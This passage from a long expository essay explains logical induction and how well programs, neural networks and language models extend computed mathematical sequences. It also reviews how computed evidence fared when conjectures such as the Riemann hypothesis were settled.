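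The *provability induction* theorem applies here. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Eₙ takes almost no time to write down, so its price on day n approaches 1 even though the proof may not arrive until much later.

To see why, suppose the price of Eₙ on day n stayed at 50 cents. A cautious trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, and only then buy another.

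| Day of purchase | Statement | Day the proof arrives | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | E₄ | 1,000 | $0.50 |
| 1,000 | E₁₀₀₀ | 10⁹⁹⁹ | $1.00 |
| 10⁹⁹⁹ | number 10⁹⁹⁹ in the sequence | 10^(10⁹⁹⁹ − 1) | $1.50 |

This trader never has more than 50 cents at risk and its profit has no upper limit, so it exploits the prices. A similar trader would exploit prices that fell below 99 cents infinitely often.

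In the table, the trader doesn't make its second profit until a day whose number has a thousand digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer traders would make money sooner, but the theorem still gives no date by which the price must rise.

"Logical Induction" compares provability induction to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many results without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the later ones before he could prove them. The comparison is slightly inexact because Ramanujan made mistakes, and provability induction applies only to sequences with no false statements. Other theorems cover sequences in which some statements are false.

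### Frequencies and calibration

Suppose the program's output is even for 70% of the values of n, and no efficient method can pick out values for which even outputs are more or less common. The sequence is then *pseudorandom* to the traders, and the price of Eₙ on day n approaches 0.7. If an efficient program can use a pattern in the outputs, the prices eventually reflect it. For instance, if 70% of outputs are still even overall, but the output is always even when n ends in 3 and is otherwise unpredictable, the prices approach 1 for those values of n and 2/3 for the rest.

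The same theorem applies to digits of pi at positions that grow so fast that nobody can calculate the digits in time. If no efficient method predicts anything about these digits, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%. This supports the usual answer of one in ten, but nobody has proved that the digits are unpredictable in this sense. Under a similar assumption about leading digits, a logical inductor passes the Benford test.

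Another theorem concerns *calibration*, the match between credences and results. Suppose that a long enough calculation would settle each statement in a sequence, and that the nth statement's price on day n is close to 80% for infinitely many n. If the share of true statements among those priced near 80% converges, it converges to about 80%.

An example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows why the condition that the share settles down matters. They describe statements in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each group are all true if a particular distant digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict these digits should give each statement a credence of one half, but it will look badly calibrated most of the time. At the end of each group, that group makes up about 90% of all the statements so far, so the share that are true is usually either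 at least about 90% or at most about 10%.

Researchers want heuristic estimators to be revised in ways nobody can predict as up or down, and a logical inductor also has a long-run version of this property. As n grows, the probability it assigns to the nth statement on day n approaches its own expectation of the probability it will assign to that statement on a chosen later day.

### What happens to Goldbach's conjecture?

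The price of Goldbach's conjecture eventually settles, because if it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices of all statements together form a coherent set of probabilities. So if the axioms prove the conjecture, its price approaches $1, and if the conjecture is false, a counterexample refutes it and the price approaches $0.

A universal statement might also be true but impossible to prove from the axioms. Its price would then settle strictly between 0 and 1, even though the deductive process would eventually confirm every case. This follows from the *non-dogmatism* theorem. Suppose the price of a statement that the axioms don't refute fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It would own more and more shares but spend no more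 than $1 in total. The statement would always be true in some open world, so the trader's possible wealth would have no limit. A similar argument, with the trader selling shares, shows that the price of a statement the axioms don't prove cannot approach 1.

A logical inductor thus lacks the property that Hutter and colleagues wanted. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that successive credences that a program can compute, and that become coherent in the limit, cannot also approach certainty in every true universal claim as its cases are verified.

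However, a logical inductor does extend the pattern a very long way. Let Gₙ be the statement that Goldbach's conjecture holds up to a tower of n tens. Suppose the conjecture is true. Then a long enough calculation would prove each Gₙ. Because Gₙ is also easy to write down, provability induction implies that the probability the inductor assigns to Gₙ on day n approaches 1. The same is true for any other computable limit, however fast it grows.

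If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, it fails only in worlds that contain "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number and which the axioms cannot rule out. The remaining doubt about the universal claim then comes from those worlds and not from any ordinary even number. A mathematician who asks whether the conjecture is true is asking only about ordinary numbers, so the final probability doesn't quite answer her question.

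Similarly, if ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic learns to assign a probability near 1 to the statement that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction below a certain length, even if that length grows as fast as any computable function. But its probability that ZFC is consistent converges to a value below 1. A process that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction could do as well on the statements about proofs of limited length. But a logical inductor also learns to assign low probabilities to the consistency of inconsistent theories before anyone finds the contradictions, provided that an efficient program can list the theories.

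### No date for any single conjecture

All these theorems concern the long run. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if someone set all its prices to 0 on day 23, because no trader can make unlimited profits from a finite number of bad days. The Mertens conjecture is false, but it holds for every value computed so far. A process that had priced it close to $1 throughout the history of computing could still be a logical inductor.

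The Riemann hypothesis has had a computer-checked proof since November 2026, so the probability the algorithm assigns to it must approach 1 if the axioms are strong enough for that proof. But the theorems don't determine whether that probability would already have been high a century ago or only after the deductive process had reached the proof.

No program can compute, for every theorem A and every margin ε, a day after which the price of A always exceeds 1 − ε. If one could, we could find out whether any statement is provable by running two searches at once. One would look for a proof, and the other for a margin ε and a later day than the computed one on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If the statement is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in general.

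Other kinds of learner sometimes have computable rates of convergence. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, identify when such rates exist for the expectations of an ordinary Bayesian learner who receives more and more information. Their results do not provide rates for logical inductors.

The algorithm is also prohibitively slow. To test a set of prices, it checks every way of labelling the statements involved as true or false, and 100 statements can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways. It may have to test a vast number of sets each day. It has no way to prioritise questions, so a mathematician couldn't direct it to work mainly on one conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's simplicity prior, an uncomputable ideal that has inspired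 practical methods.

Provability induction also doesn't apply to sequences of theorems that no efficient program can write down. One example is the sequence of true statements of the form "The digit of pi in this position is d", again for positions that grow too fast to calculate the digits in time. A program would have to find the digits before it could write these statements, so their probabilities can stay near one in ten until the calculations finish.

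Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues begin their paper by asking how much this result should raise someone's credence in the twin prime conjecture, which requires a distance of exactly 2. Logical induction doesn't give a number, because it is a standard for an infinite series of credences, and any credence that someone holds today could belong to a series that meets the standard.

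Later work has used the framework mainly as a theoretical model. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* considers bets on claims that no finite amount of evidence could settle, such as, it seems, the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses logical induction in connection with programs that decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about each other. Such a search either succeeds within its time limit or fails, whereas logical induction would give the program a degree of confidence to act on.

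### Choosing which theorems to reveal

A bounded reasoner may also be vulnerable to the order in which it learns theorems. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski considers a reasoner with computable credences that updates them by the usual Bayesian rule when it sees a proof. An adversary who presents only valid proofs can push the reasoner's credence in a wide variety of statements up or down as far as he likes. Demski writes in *An Untrollable Mathematician* that the adversary can also reverse direction as often as he likes.

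The adversary can move the reasoner's credences by revealing only proofs of implications. If the reasoner has a credence of 1/2 in a statement x, the adversary finds a consequence y of x to which the reasoner gives a credence of 1/2 given x. He then reveals a proof of "if x, then y". This rules out the case where x is true and y is false, which had a credence of 1/4, so the credence in x falls to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. Ten proofs of this kind reduce the odds on x from even to 1 to 1,024. To raise the credence again, he reveals consequences of "not x" in the same way.

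The adversary can always find a consequence y of x to which the reasoner, assuming x, gives a credence of 1/2 or less. If the reasoner instead gave every consequence of x a credence above 1/2, it would give every statement that x refutes a credence below 1/2. A program could then use these credences to separate the consequences of x from the statements x refutes, but logicians have proved that no program can do this when x is consistent with the axioms of arithmetic. If x contradicts the axioms, every statement follows from it, and such a y is even easier to find.

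Demski was less concerned about a real adversary than about bad luck, since a run of theorems that all happen to move the reasoner's credence in the same direction would have the same effect. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski argues that the reasoner can't protect itself by learning to predict which theorems come next. A reasoner that predicts well enough must either have credences that no program can compute or be incoherent. One that avoids both will predict too weakly to become certain of some consistent patterns.

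Sam Eisenstat proposed a remedy that changes what the reasoner assumes it learns from a proof. The reasoner imagines that someone announces true statements drawn at random, with a fixed chance μ(S) for each statement S, and skips any that contradict earlier announcements. It then treats a proof of S as evidence that S came up next in the draw, which is more specific than S being true. As long as the announcements haven't ruled S out, its chance of coming up next is at least μ(S). The reasoner's credence in S therefore can't fall below μ(S), and by the same reasoning it can't rise above 1 − μ(not S).

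A reader commenting on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that the chances μ(S) must add up to 1, so fewer than 1,000 statements can have a chance above 0.001. For nearly all statements, the limits are so close to 0 and 1 that an adversary could still cause very wide swings in probability. The remedy is therefore useful for a short list of important conjectures but offers little protection for a whole infinite sequence.

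A logical inductor's prices eventually settle for any order of theorems that a program can generate, even one that responds to earlier prices, because a trader could profit from endless swings. The tradeoff is that the prices may be incoherent on any particular day and become coherent only in the limit. An adversary can still cause large swings at first, and the convergence guarantee doesn't limit how many.

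## How well do programs and neural networks extend computed sequences?

A logical inductor is far too slow to run, so predicting the next value of a real sequence requires a simpler method. The usual one is to find a rule that produces the known terms, use it to compute more terms, and compare those with terms not used to choose the rule.

### Recovering a recurrence

In a linear recurrence of order d, each term is a fixed combination of the d terms before it. Suppose someone has only the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3 and guesses that each term is s times the previous term plus t times the one before that. The third and fourth terms give

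2 = s + t and 3 = 2s + t,

so s = 1 and t = 1. In general, 2d terms give d equations for the d unknown multipliers, which is usually enough to find them.

The terms used to find a rule cannot also test it, because almost any four numbers fit some rule of the form "s times the last term, plus t times the term before last". The first four primes, 2, 3, 5 and 7, fit the rule with s = −1 and t = 4. That rule predicts that the fifth prime is 13, but it is 11. The Fibonacci rule, found from 1, 1, 2 and 3, predicts 5, 8, 13 and 21, and each of these predictions tests the rule. If a theorem guarantees that the sequence has a recurrence of order at most d, then 2d terms are enough to prove the rule, and no test is needed.

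Without such a theorem, a recurrence can pass a great many tests and still be wrong. Start with 10 and 219, and let each later term be the whole number nearest to the square of the last term divided by the term before it. The sequence continues 4,796, 105,030, 2,300,104, and it seems to satisfy

aₙ = 22aₙ₋₁ − 3aₙ₋₂ + 18aₙ₋₃ − 11aₙ₋₄.

Eight terms are enough to find these multipliers, and the recurrence matches more than a thousand further terms, but it fails after about 1,400 terms. It gives the whole number nearest the exact quotient only while its value is within one half of that quotient. The difference between the value and the quotient oscillates around zero, with swings that start at about a third and grow by about 0.03% per term until one exceeds a half.

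A similar guess turned out to be right. The sequence starts with 4 and 16, and each later term is the largest whole number *below* the corresponding quotient, which gives 63, 248, 976 and so on. In 2016 M. F. Hasler conjectured that each term is four times the previous one minus the term three places back. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, reports that a language model proved this for about $3 and that the proof passed the proof checker Lean. The proof shows by induction that the gap always stays within the permitted range. In the other sequence, the gap eventually leaves that range, but only after a very large number of terms.

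### Relations between constants

Integer-relation search looks for relations among constants, much as recurrence-finding looks for relations among the terms of a sequence. It seeks whole-number multipliers, not all zero, for which the multiplied constants add up to zero. For example, if x = 3.146264369942, trying every combination of 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ with multipliers from −10 to 10 shows that x⁴ − 10x² + 1 is zero to within the rounding error in x. This x is √2 + √3 rounded to twelve decimal places, and √2 + √3 satisfies the relation exactly.

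The 21⁵ combinations, about four million, have values covering a range of nearly 3,000, so a few should come within a thousandth of zero by luck. The chance that any would come within 10⁻¹⁰ is only about one in four million. In general, m constants and multipliers of D digits give roughly 10 to the power Dm combinations, so a convincing match must agree to comfortably more than Dm digits.

Practical searches use algorithms such as PSLQ, which are faster than trying every combination. In 1995 Simon Plouffe used one to find a formula for pi that lets a computer calculate a distant binary digit without calculating the earlier ones. He proved the formula with David Bailey and Peter Borwein.

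Two numbers can agree to hundreds of digits without being equal. The sum of ⌊n tanh π⌋/10ⁿ over n = 1, 2, 3, …, where tanh π is about 0.99627 and ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer, agrees with 1/81 to 268 decimal places but is not equal to it. Jonathan and Peter Borwein discussed formulas like this in *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud* (1992).

The failure occurs because tanh π is slightly less than 1. For every n up to 268, the whole part of n tanh π is n − 1, and the sum of (n − 1)/10ⁿ over all n is exactly 1/81. At n = 269, n tanh π is more than 1 below n, so its whole part drops to n − 2 and the sum first differs from 1/81 in the 269th decimal place.

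Some current benchmarks for AI systems rely on numerical matches like these. Adamczewski describes HorizonMath, which accepts a proposed formula for a constant if the formula agrees with a high-precision value. Its makers say such formulas are best regarded as conjectures until proven.

### Counting the rules that could fit

The same counting argument applies to rules of any kind. At most 2ᵏ rules have descriptions k bits long, and there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. If the data were n random bits, the probability that some k-bit rule would reproduce them is therefore at most about 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ.

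For example, a language with 14 symbols can express the factorial function in six of them. There are 14⁶ strings of six symbols, fewer than 2²³. The first ten factorials, from 1 to 362,880, take up 77 bits in binary. The probability that 77 random bits would match the output of some six-symbol program is at most 2⁻⁵⁴, or about one in 10¹⁶.

This calculation guards well against chance matches, but the sequences mathematicians study are not random. The 268 matching digits of 1/81 amount to about 890 bits, far more than the formula needs, so the match certainly had a reason, but that reason stopped applying at n = 269. The most likely alternative to a short rule is another short rule that agrees with it for a while, and counting bits doesn't rule that out.

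### Programs tested on a hundred further terms

The 14-symbol language comes from *Alien Coding* (Gauthier, Olšák and Urban, 2023), the largest test of rule-finding of this kind. The paper used the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which then held about 350,000 sequences. The language has the numbers 0, 1 and 2, basic arithmetic, a conditional, two kinds of loop, and a search for numbers that meet a condition.

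The system began with random programs and used none written by people. In each round, a neural network trained on the sequences solved so far, then proposed 240 programs for every sequence in the encyclopedia. For each sequence, a checker saved the shortest and the fastest programs that reproduced all the terms in its entry. After 190 rounds, the system had programs for 78,118 sequences.

For 40,577 of these, the OEIS also supplies 100 further terms in a separate file. Gauthier and colleagues ran both programs on them.

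| | Shortest programs | Fastest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 40,577 | 40,577 |
| Ran out of time | 14,701 | 11,056 |
| Finished | 25,876 | 29,521 |
| Right, as a share of those that finished | 90.57% | 77.51% |
| Right, as a share of all tested | about 58% | about 56% |

Among the programs that finished, the shortest were clearly more reliable, as we would expect from a simplicity prior. The errors suggest why. Gauthier and colleagues say that a common one was relying on an approximation to a number such as pi. A program that used 355/113 for pi would give the correct whole part of nπ for every n up to 112 and the wrong one at 113. In a language whose only constants are 0, 1 and 2, a fraction like that takes many symbols to write, so a preference for short programs counts against it, while a preference for fast programs doesn't.

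Selecting programs for speed also favours loops that stop too soon. Many of the programs pack two numbers into one, and unpacking a number x takes about √(2x) steps. The programs set the number of steps with simple formulas such as 2 + x/5. As the search came to favour speed, the formulas allowed fewer steps, and some allowed too few for certain values of x.

The last row of the table makes the advantage of short programs look much less secure. The shortest programs ran out of time more often than the fastest, and if unfinished programs count as wrong, they were right on 58% of all the sequences tested, compared with 56% for the fastest. Nobody knows what the unfinished programs would have produced, but if all of them were right, the shares would be 94% and 84%. Comparing the two kinds on the sequences where both finished would have been more informative. The result supports a preference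 for short rules, but 90.57% is not the chance that a short program chosen from the whole collection is right.

### Proving that two programs agree

A program can match every term in an OEIS entry and still compute something else. For example, the rule that n is prime if n is greater than 1 and divides 2ⁿ − 2 correctly gives the first 68 primes, but then gives 341, which is 11 × 31. The main OEIS entry for the primes lists only the first 58 primes. A hundred more terms would expose the error, but other incorrect rules fail later.

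Gauthier and Urban (2025), in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, tried to prove that the shortest and fastest programs for a sequence agree on every input. They did this for 16,197 sequences where relating the two programs seemed to require mathematical induction. For the triangular numbers, for example, the shortest program adds 1 + 2 + … + x in a loop, and the fastest computes (x² + x)/2.

Z3 is a program that searches for proofs automatically, but it must be given the statement to prove by induction. In this example, a suitable statement is that x² + x is twice the loop's total after x steps. A neural network generated such statements, Z3 spent a fifth of a second on each attempt, and the network trained on the successes. This proved 5,565 of the pairs equal. Methods designed by hand proved 5,079, and the two approaches together proved 6,351, or 39% of the pairs.

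For those pairs, a proof shows that the two programs agree on all inputs, not just the finite set compared. Both could still differ from the sequence that the OEIS entry defines, unless someone also proves that one of them matches the definition. The other 61% of pairs remain open, and failing to find a proof in a fifth of a second is very weak evidence that two programs differ.

### Predicting the next term directly

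A neural network can also guess the next term without writing down any rule. In *IntSeqBERT*, Nakasho (2026) trained one on about 220,000 OEIS sequences. The network receives each term as a size and the remainders when the term is divided by each whole number from 2 to 101. It predicts the size and remainders of a missing term, and a conventional program then looks for a whole number that fits them.

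On 10,000 sequences it had not seen, the system predicted the final term exactly in 19.09% of cases. A standard network that treats each whole number as a separate word did so in 2.59%. Part of the difference arose because the standard network's vocabulary stopped at 19,999, but that network also did much worse on small numbers.

| Size of the term | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Below 100 | 68.34% |
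| 100 to 100,000 | 20.82% |
| 100,000 to 10²⁰ | 0.31% |

The network predicted the sizes of terms well. In a related test with missing terms anywhere in the sequence, 95.85% of its predictions were within a factor of about three of the true value. It had trouble with exact values because recovering a large number requires getting many remainders right at once, and on average it got each remainder right about half the time. Even the 68% may be too high, since Nakasho split the sequences at random and the training set may have included close relatives of a test sequence.

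Someone who knows the Fibonacci rule can compute the thousandth term as reliably as the tenth. A network that only estimates sizes and remainders becomes less useful as the terms grow, which is where a prediction would save the most work. Gauthier and colleagues thought their system would have been practically unusable if its network had to produce the next 100 numbers directly instead of producing a program to compute them.

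Language models now do better by combining the two approaches. Adamczewski gave them ordinary mathematical software and 492 open conjectures from the OEIS, and asked for a computer-checked proof or disproof of each. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them at a cost of at most $50 per attempt. Some of its disproofs found exceptions far beyond the early ones. For example, Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2015 that 1, 4 and 6 are the only numbers with exactly one representation of a certain kind as a sum of two counts of primes, but the model proved that 51,156 also has exactly one. The results show that such patterns can now be tested cheaply, but they are weaker evidence about famous problems, because most of these conjectures had probably received little attention.

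### Filling in an addition table

Networks can predict uncomputed values almost perfectly when the values form a finite table with enough structure. One example is addition modulo 113, which subtracts 113 from any sum that reaches 113. The table has 12,769 entries. In a typical experiment from *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), the network trains on a random 30% of them and has to predict the rest. It receives the numbers as arbitrary labels, with no indication that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

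*Grokking* (2022) reported that a network's accuracy on the missing entries can stay near chance long after the network has memorised its training entries, and then climb towards 100%. The paper named this delayed success "grokking".

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network adds. The network was a small transformer, the type used in language models, and its calculation has three steps:

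1. For a few whole numbers k, it turns a and b into the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, and represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and the matching one for sines. This gives the angle for a + b. Full turns make no difference to an angle, so there is no need to subtract 113.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes the cosine of 2πk(a + b − c)/113 and adds up the results for the different values of k. The cosine is 1 for the correct answer, whatever k is.

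More than one value of k is needed. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by 1 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. With k = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61, so adding the two scores clearly separates it from the correct answer.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in a simpler network, which has 512 units and adds modulo 23. The weights of each unit follow a cosine curve with a single frequency k. One unit alone gives a noisy answer, but the errors cancel when the network adds all the units, much as in a majority vote. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), multiplication works in a related way, with the network in effect adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 2 × 4 = 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶ = 1.

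The 3,830 or so training sums are consistent with any values for the other entries, not just those that follow the same rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that training favours the general method because the usual procedure penalises large weights, and the general method can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs. In this setting the penalty acts rather like a preference for simple rules, but it doesn't explain why training arrives at sines and cosines in particular. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) noted that earlier work had not fully answered that question and tried to derive the answer from the training data.

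A network may also have learned the general method while its answers are still wrong. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) trained networks on data with so many wrong labels that the networks scored only 0.40%. Idealised networks built from the angles in the trained networks' weights scored 95.8%.

### Longer inputs

Filling in a table is easier in one important way than extending a sequence, because every number from 0 to 112 appears in the training sums and only certain pairs are missing. The network has no input for 113 or any larger number, so it cannot extend the table.

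Ordinary addition has no largest case, and going beyond the training examples has been much harder for networks. Jelassi and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained transformers on numbers with up to five digits. With a suitable way of marking positions, the networks could add 15-digit numbers, but the same change did not work for multiplication. McLeish and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, labeled each digit with its place in its number. Networks trained on sums of up to 20 digits then reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

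A person who learns to add column by column applies the same rule to every column. A network trained on only 20 columns may have learned a different rule for each, which would leave it with none for the twenty-first. The place labels helped because they marked which digits belong together, a fact about addition that the researchers supplied. For a sequence whose rule is unknown, nobody can be sure which hint to supply. A program with a loop avoids the problem because it handles the twenty-first column with the same instructions as the first.

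### A function that looks random

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if n is divisible by a square greater than 1. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The Mertens function is the sum of μ(1) through μ(n). The known ways to calculate μ(n) essentially require factoring n, which is slow for large n, so a network that could predict μ(n) would be useful.

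Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, gave small transformers the remainders of n on division by the first 100 primes, for n up to 10¹³. These remainders determine n, but they do not directly show whether a square such as 4 divides n, which would make μ(n) zero. The networks predicted whether μ(n) is zero with 70.64% accuracy, compared with 60.79% for always answering "not zero".

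Lowry-Duda then traced the improvement and found that the remainders for 2 and 3 alone gave 70.1% accuracy. Most of the effect comes from even and odd numbers. About 81% of odd numbers have no square factor, but only 41% of even numbers do, so guessing "not zero" for odd numbers and "zero" for even ones is right about 70% of the time. The network had learned a real difference in frequency, which a mathematician could have derived in a few lines. When μ(n) was not zero, the networks could not tell 1 from −1. Lowry-Duda challenged others to do this with more than 51% accuracy, using inputs that are quick to compute.

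*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, April 2026) helps to explain the difficulty. It proves that, once the numbers are large enough, a standard form of training will almost certainly fail to predict μ(n) noticeably better than always guessing 0. The proof covers networks of any width and depth, and it allows the number of training steps to grow as any fixed power of the size of the input. It assumes that n is encoded by its remainders or its digits, and that the training method adds noise. The theorem does not cover a transformer that learns its own encoding, although Pozdnyakov expects that to fail as well. He also notes that the generalised Riemann hypothesis implies stronger bounds.

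Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026), in *Arithmetic functions and learning theory*, showed that the Möbius function up to R belongs to a class of functions that no method can learn reliably from random examples unless the number of examples is proportional to R. This limit applies only to methods that must work for every function in the class, so a particular member could still be easy to learn. Anyone who can factor n can compute μ(n) from its definition without any examples.

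### Elliptic curves and knots

Neural networks have helped mathematicians find previously missed patterns in elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. For each prime p, the number a_p is p minus the number of solutions modulo p. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others, apart from finitely many.

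In 2022 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Pozdnyakov were studying why simple programs could predict the rank from the values of a_p. They averaged a_p over thousands of curves with the same rank and similar complexity, and the averages rose and fell in regular waves as p increased. They called the waves "murmurations", after the movements of starling flocks. Nina Zubrilina soon proved that a closely related family of modular forms has a similar pattern. In *Learning Euler Factors of Elliptic Curves* (2025), Babei, Charton and colleagues trained networks to predict a missing a_p from the values at other primes, and reported high accuracy.

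For both curves and the Möbius function, the inputs can contain enough information to determine the answer. By a bound like Sturm's, enough values of a_p determine all the rest for curves of limited complexity, and the remainders determine n and therefore μ(n). But the networks succeeded only where the answer was also correlated with simple features of the input.

A correlation can be strong throughout a large dataset and still mislead. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, studied knots, which are closed loops in space. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number from algebra, using measurements of the geometry of the space around the knot. Three of the measurements mattered far more than the others, and the researchers combined them into a quantity they called the slope. They then conjectured that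 the slope is close to twice the signature, with a difference of less than

c₁ × volume + c₂

for some constants c₁ and c₂. The volume here is that of the space around the knot, measured in its own geometry.

Several large collections of knots, which the researchers had generated in different ways, supported the conjecture, but it was false. The researchers found counterexamples by constructing knots from braids of a special form, and then proved a corrected version in which the difference is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of the *injectivity radius*. This radius is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. In practice it is rarely very small, even for knots with a large volume, so the extra factor made little difference for almost all the knots in the collections. Millions more knots from the same sources would probably have supported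 the false conjecture too.

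## How has computed evidence fared when conjectures were settled?

The researchers who proposed the false conjecture about knots soon refuted it themselves. Other conjectures had supporters for years or decades before anyone settled them. Between 2023 and November 2026, mathematicians proved or disproved five well-known ones. People had believed some of these largely because of computed evidence, but computation had little to do with their belief in others.

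### The Riemann hypothesis

Riemann calculated the first few zeros of the zeta function by hand. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the later records: 15 zeros in 1903, 1,041 in the mid-1930s, 25,000 in 1956 and 1.5 billion in 1986. In *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12* (2020), Platt and Trudgian found that the lowest 12,363,153,437,138 nontrivial zeros above the horizontal axis are all on the critical line.

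A check of this kind can prove that the zeros it covers are exactly on the line, even though a computer calculates only approximate values. The program uses a function Z(t) that takes only real values and is zero exactly when the zeta function has a zero on the line at height t. If Z changes sign between two heights, there must be a zero on the line between them. A separate formula gives the total number of nontrivial zeros up to a given height, on or off the line. If the program finds that many sign changes, all the zeros up to that height are on the line. Up to height 50, for example, Z changes sign ten times, and the formula gives a total of ten zeros.

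Rounding errors could make either count wrong. Xavier Gourdon and Patrick Demichel reported a check of ten trillion zeros in 2004, but no peer-reviewed journal published it, and Platt and Trudgian found it unclear how the computation kept such errors from building up. Their own program calculated a range certain to contain the true value of each quantity. It used about 7.5 million hours of processor time.

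Mathematicians also had theoretical reasons to believe the Riemann hypothesis. *Three Lectures on the Riemann Zeta-Function* lists proofs that no zeros lie in a certain region close to the line with real part 1, proofs that zeros far from the critical line are rare, and proofs of similar hypotheses for other zeta functions.

Some experts still doubted the Riemann hypothesis. Ivić, in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, lists Littlewood among the famous mathematicians said to have thought it false. One of Ivić's own reasons was a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn constructed. It has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function and infinitely many zeros on the critical line, but it also has zeros off the line, one of them at a height of only about 86. Ivić thought the most likely explanation was that this function, unlike the zeta function, does not equal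 a product with one factor for each prime. But he doubted that the product influences the zeta function's behavior as far as the critical line.

Another worry was that the computations had not gone nearly far enough. The formula for the number of zeros up to height t has a smooth part and a fluctuating part, S(t). At height 50 the smooth part is 9.42, so S(50) is 0.58. According to Farmer (2022), in *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Odlyzko warned that the zeta function was unlikely to show its true nature until S(t) was routinely over 100. The largest value anyone had calculated was 3.345. By a theorem of Atle Selberg, the typical size of S(t) is about

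(1/π) √(½ ln ln t).

For this to reach 100, the logarithm of t would have to be a number with more than 85,000 digits. *A computational history of prime numbers and Riemann zeros* (2018) warns more generally that a quantity that grows like ln ln ln x looks on a computer as if it had stopped growing.

Farmer accepted Odlyzko's warning but thought that none of the published arguments gave a good reason to expect the hypothesis to fail. Several relied on surprising behaviour of the zeros or of the function's largest values. He replied with examples from random matrices of a type whose corresponding zeros all lie on a circle by construction. If similar behaviour occurs there, it is not a sign that zeros of the zeta function will leave the line. He added that he was not trying to persuade anyone that the hypothesis was true.

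### What Alpöge proved

In October 2026 OpenAI released two proofs of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that some vertical strip just to the left of real part 1 contains no zeros. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, obtained the full result on 16 November and announced it four days later in a four-page note. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that his attempts to get a readable text from Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. He therefore released only the formal proof, about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

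The code proves five theorems, which Rubinstein explains amount to the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions. These functions replace the numerators in the series for ζ(s) with a repeating pattern, as in

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …,

which concerns primes that leave remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The generalised hypothesis states that every zero of such a function with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. Similar hypotheses for other families, such as the L-functions of elliptic curves, are separate statements.

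A formal proof can fail to establish the intended theorem if the code states the wrong one. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools found the statements identical. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein's check found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

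Mathematicians know that the theorem is true but are only beginning to understand why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao expected the proof to take some time to digest. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that bound to thirteen further statements in classical language, all of which are proved in the Lean code but none fully in the draft.

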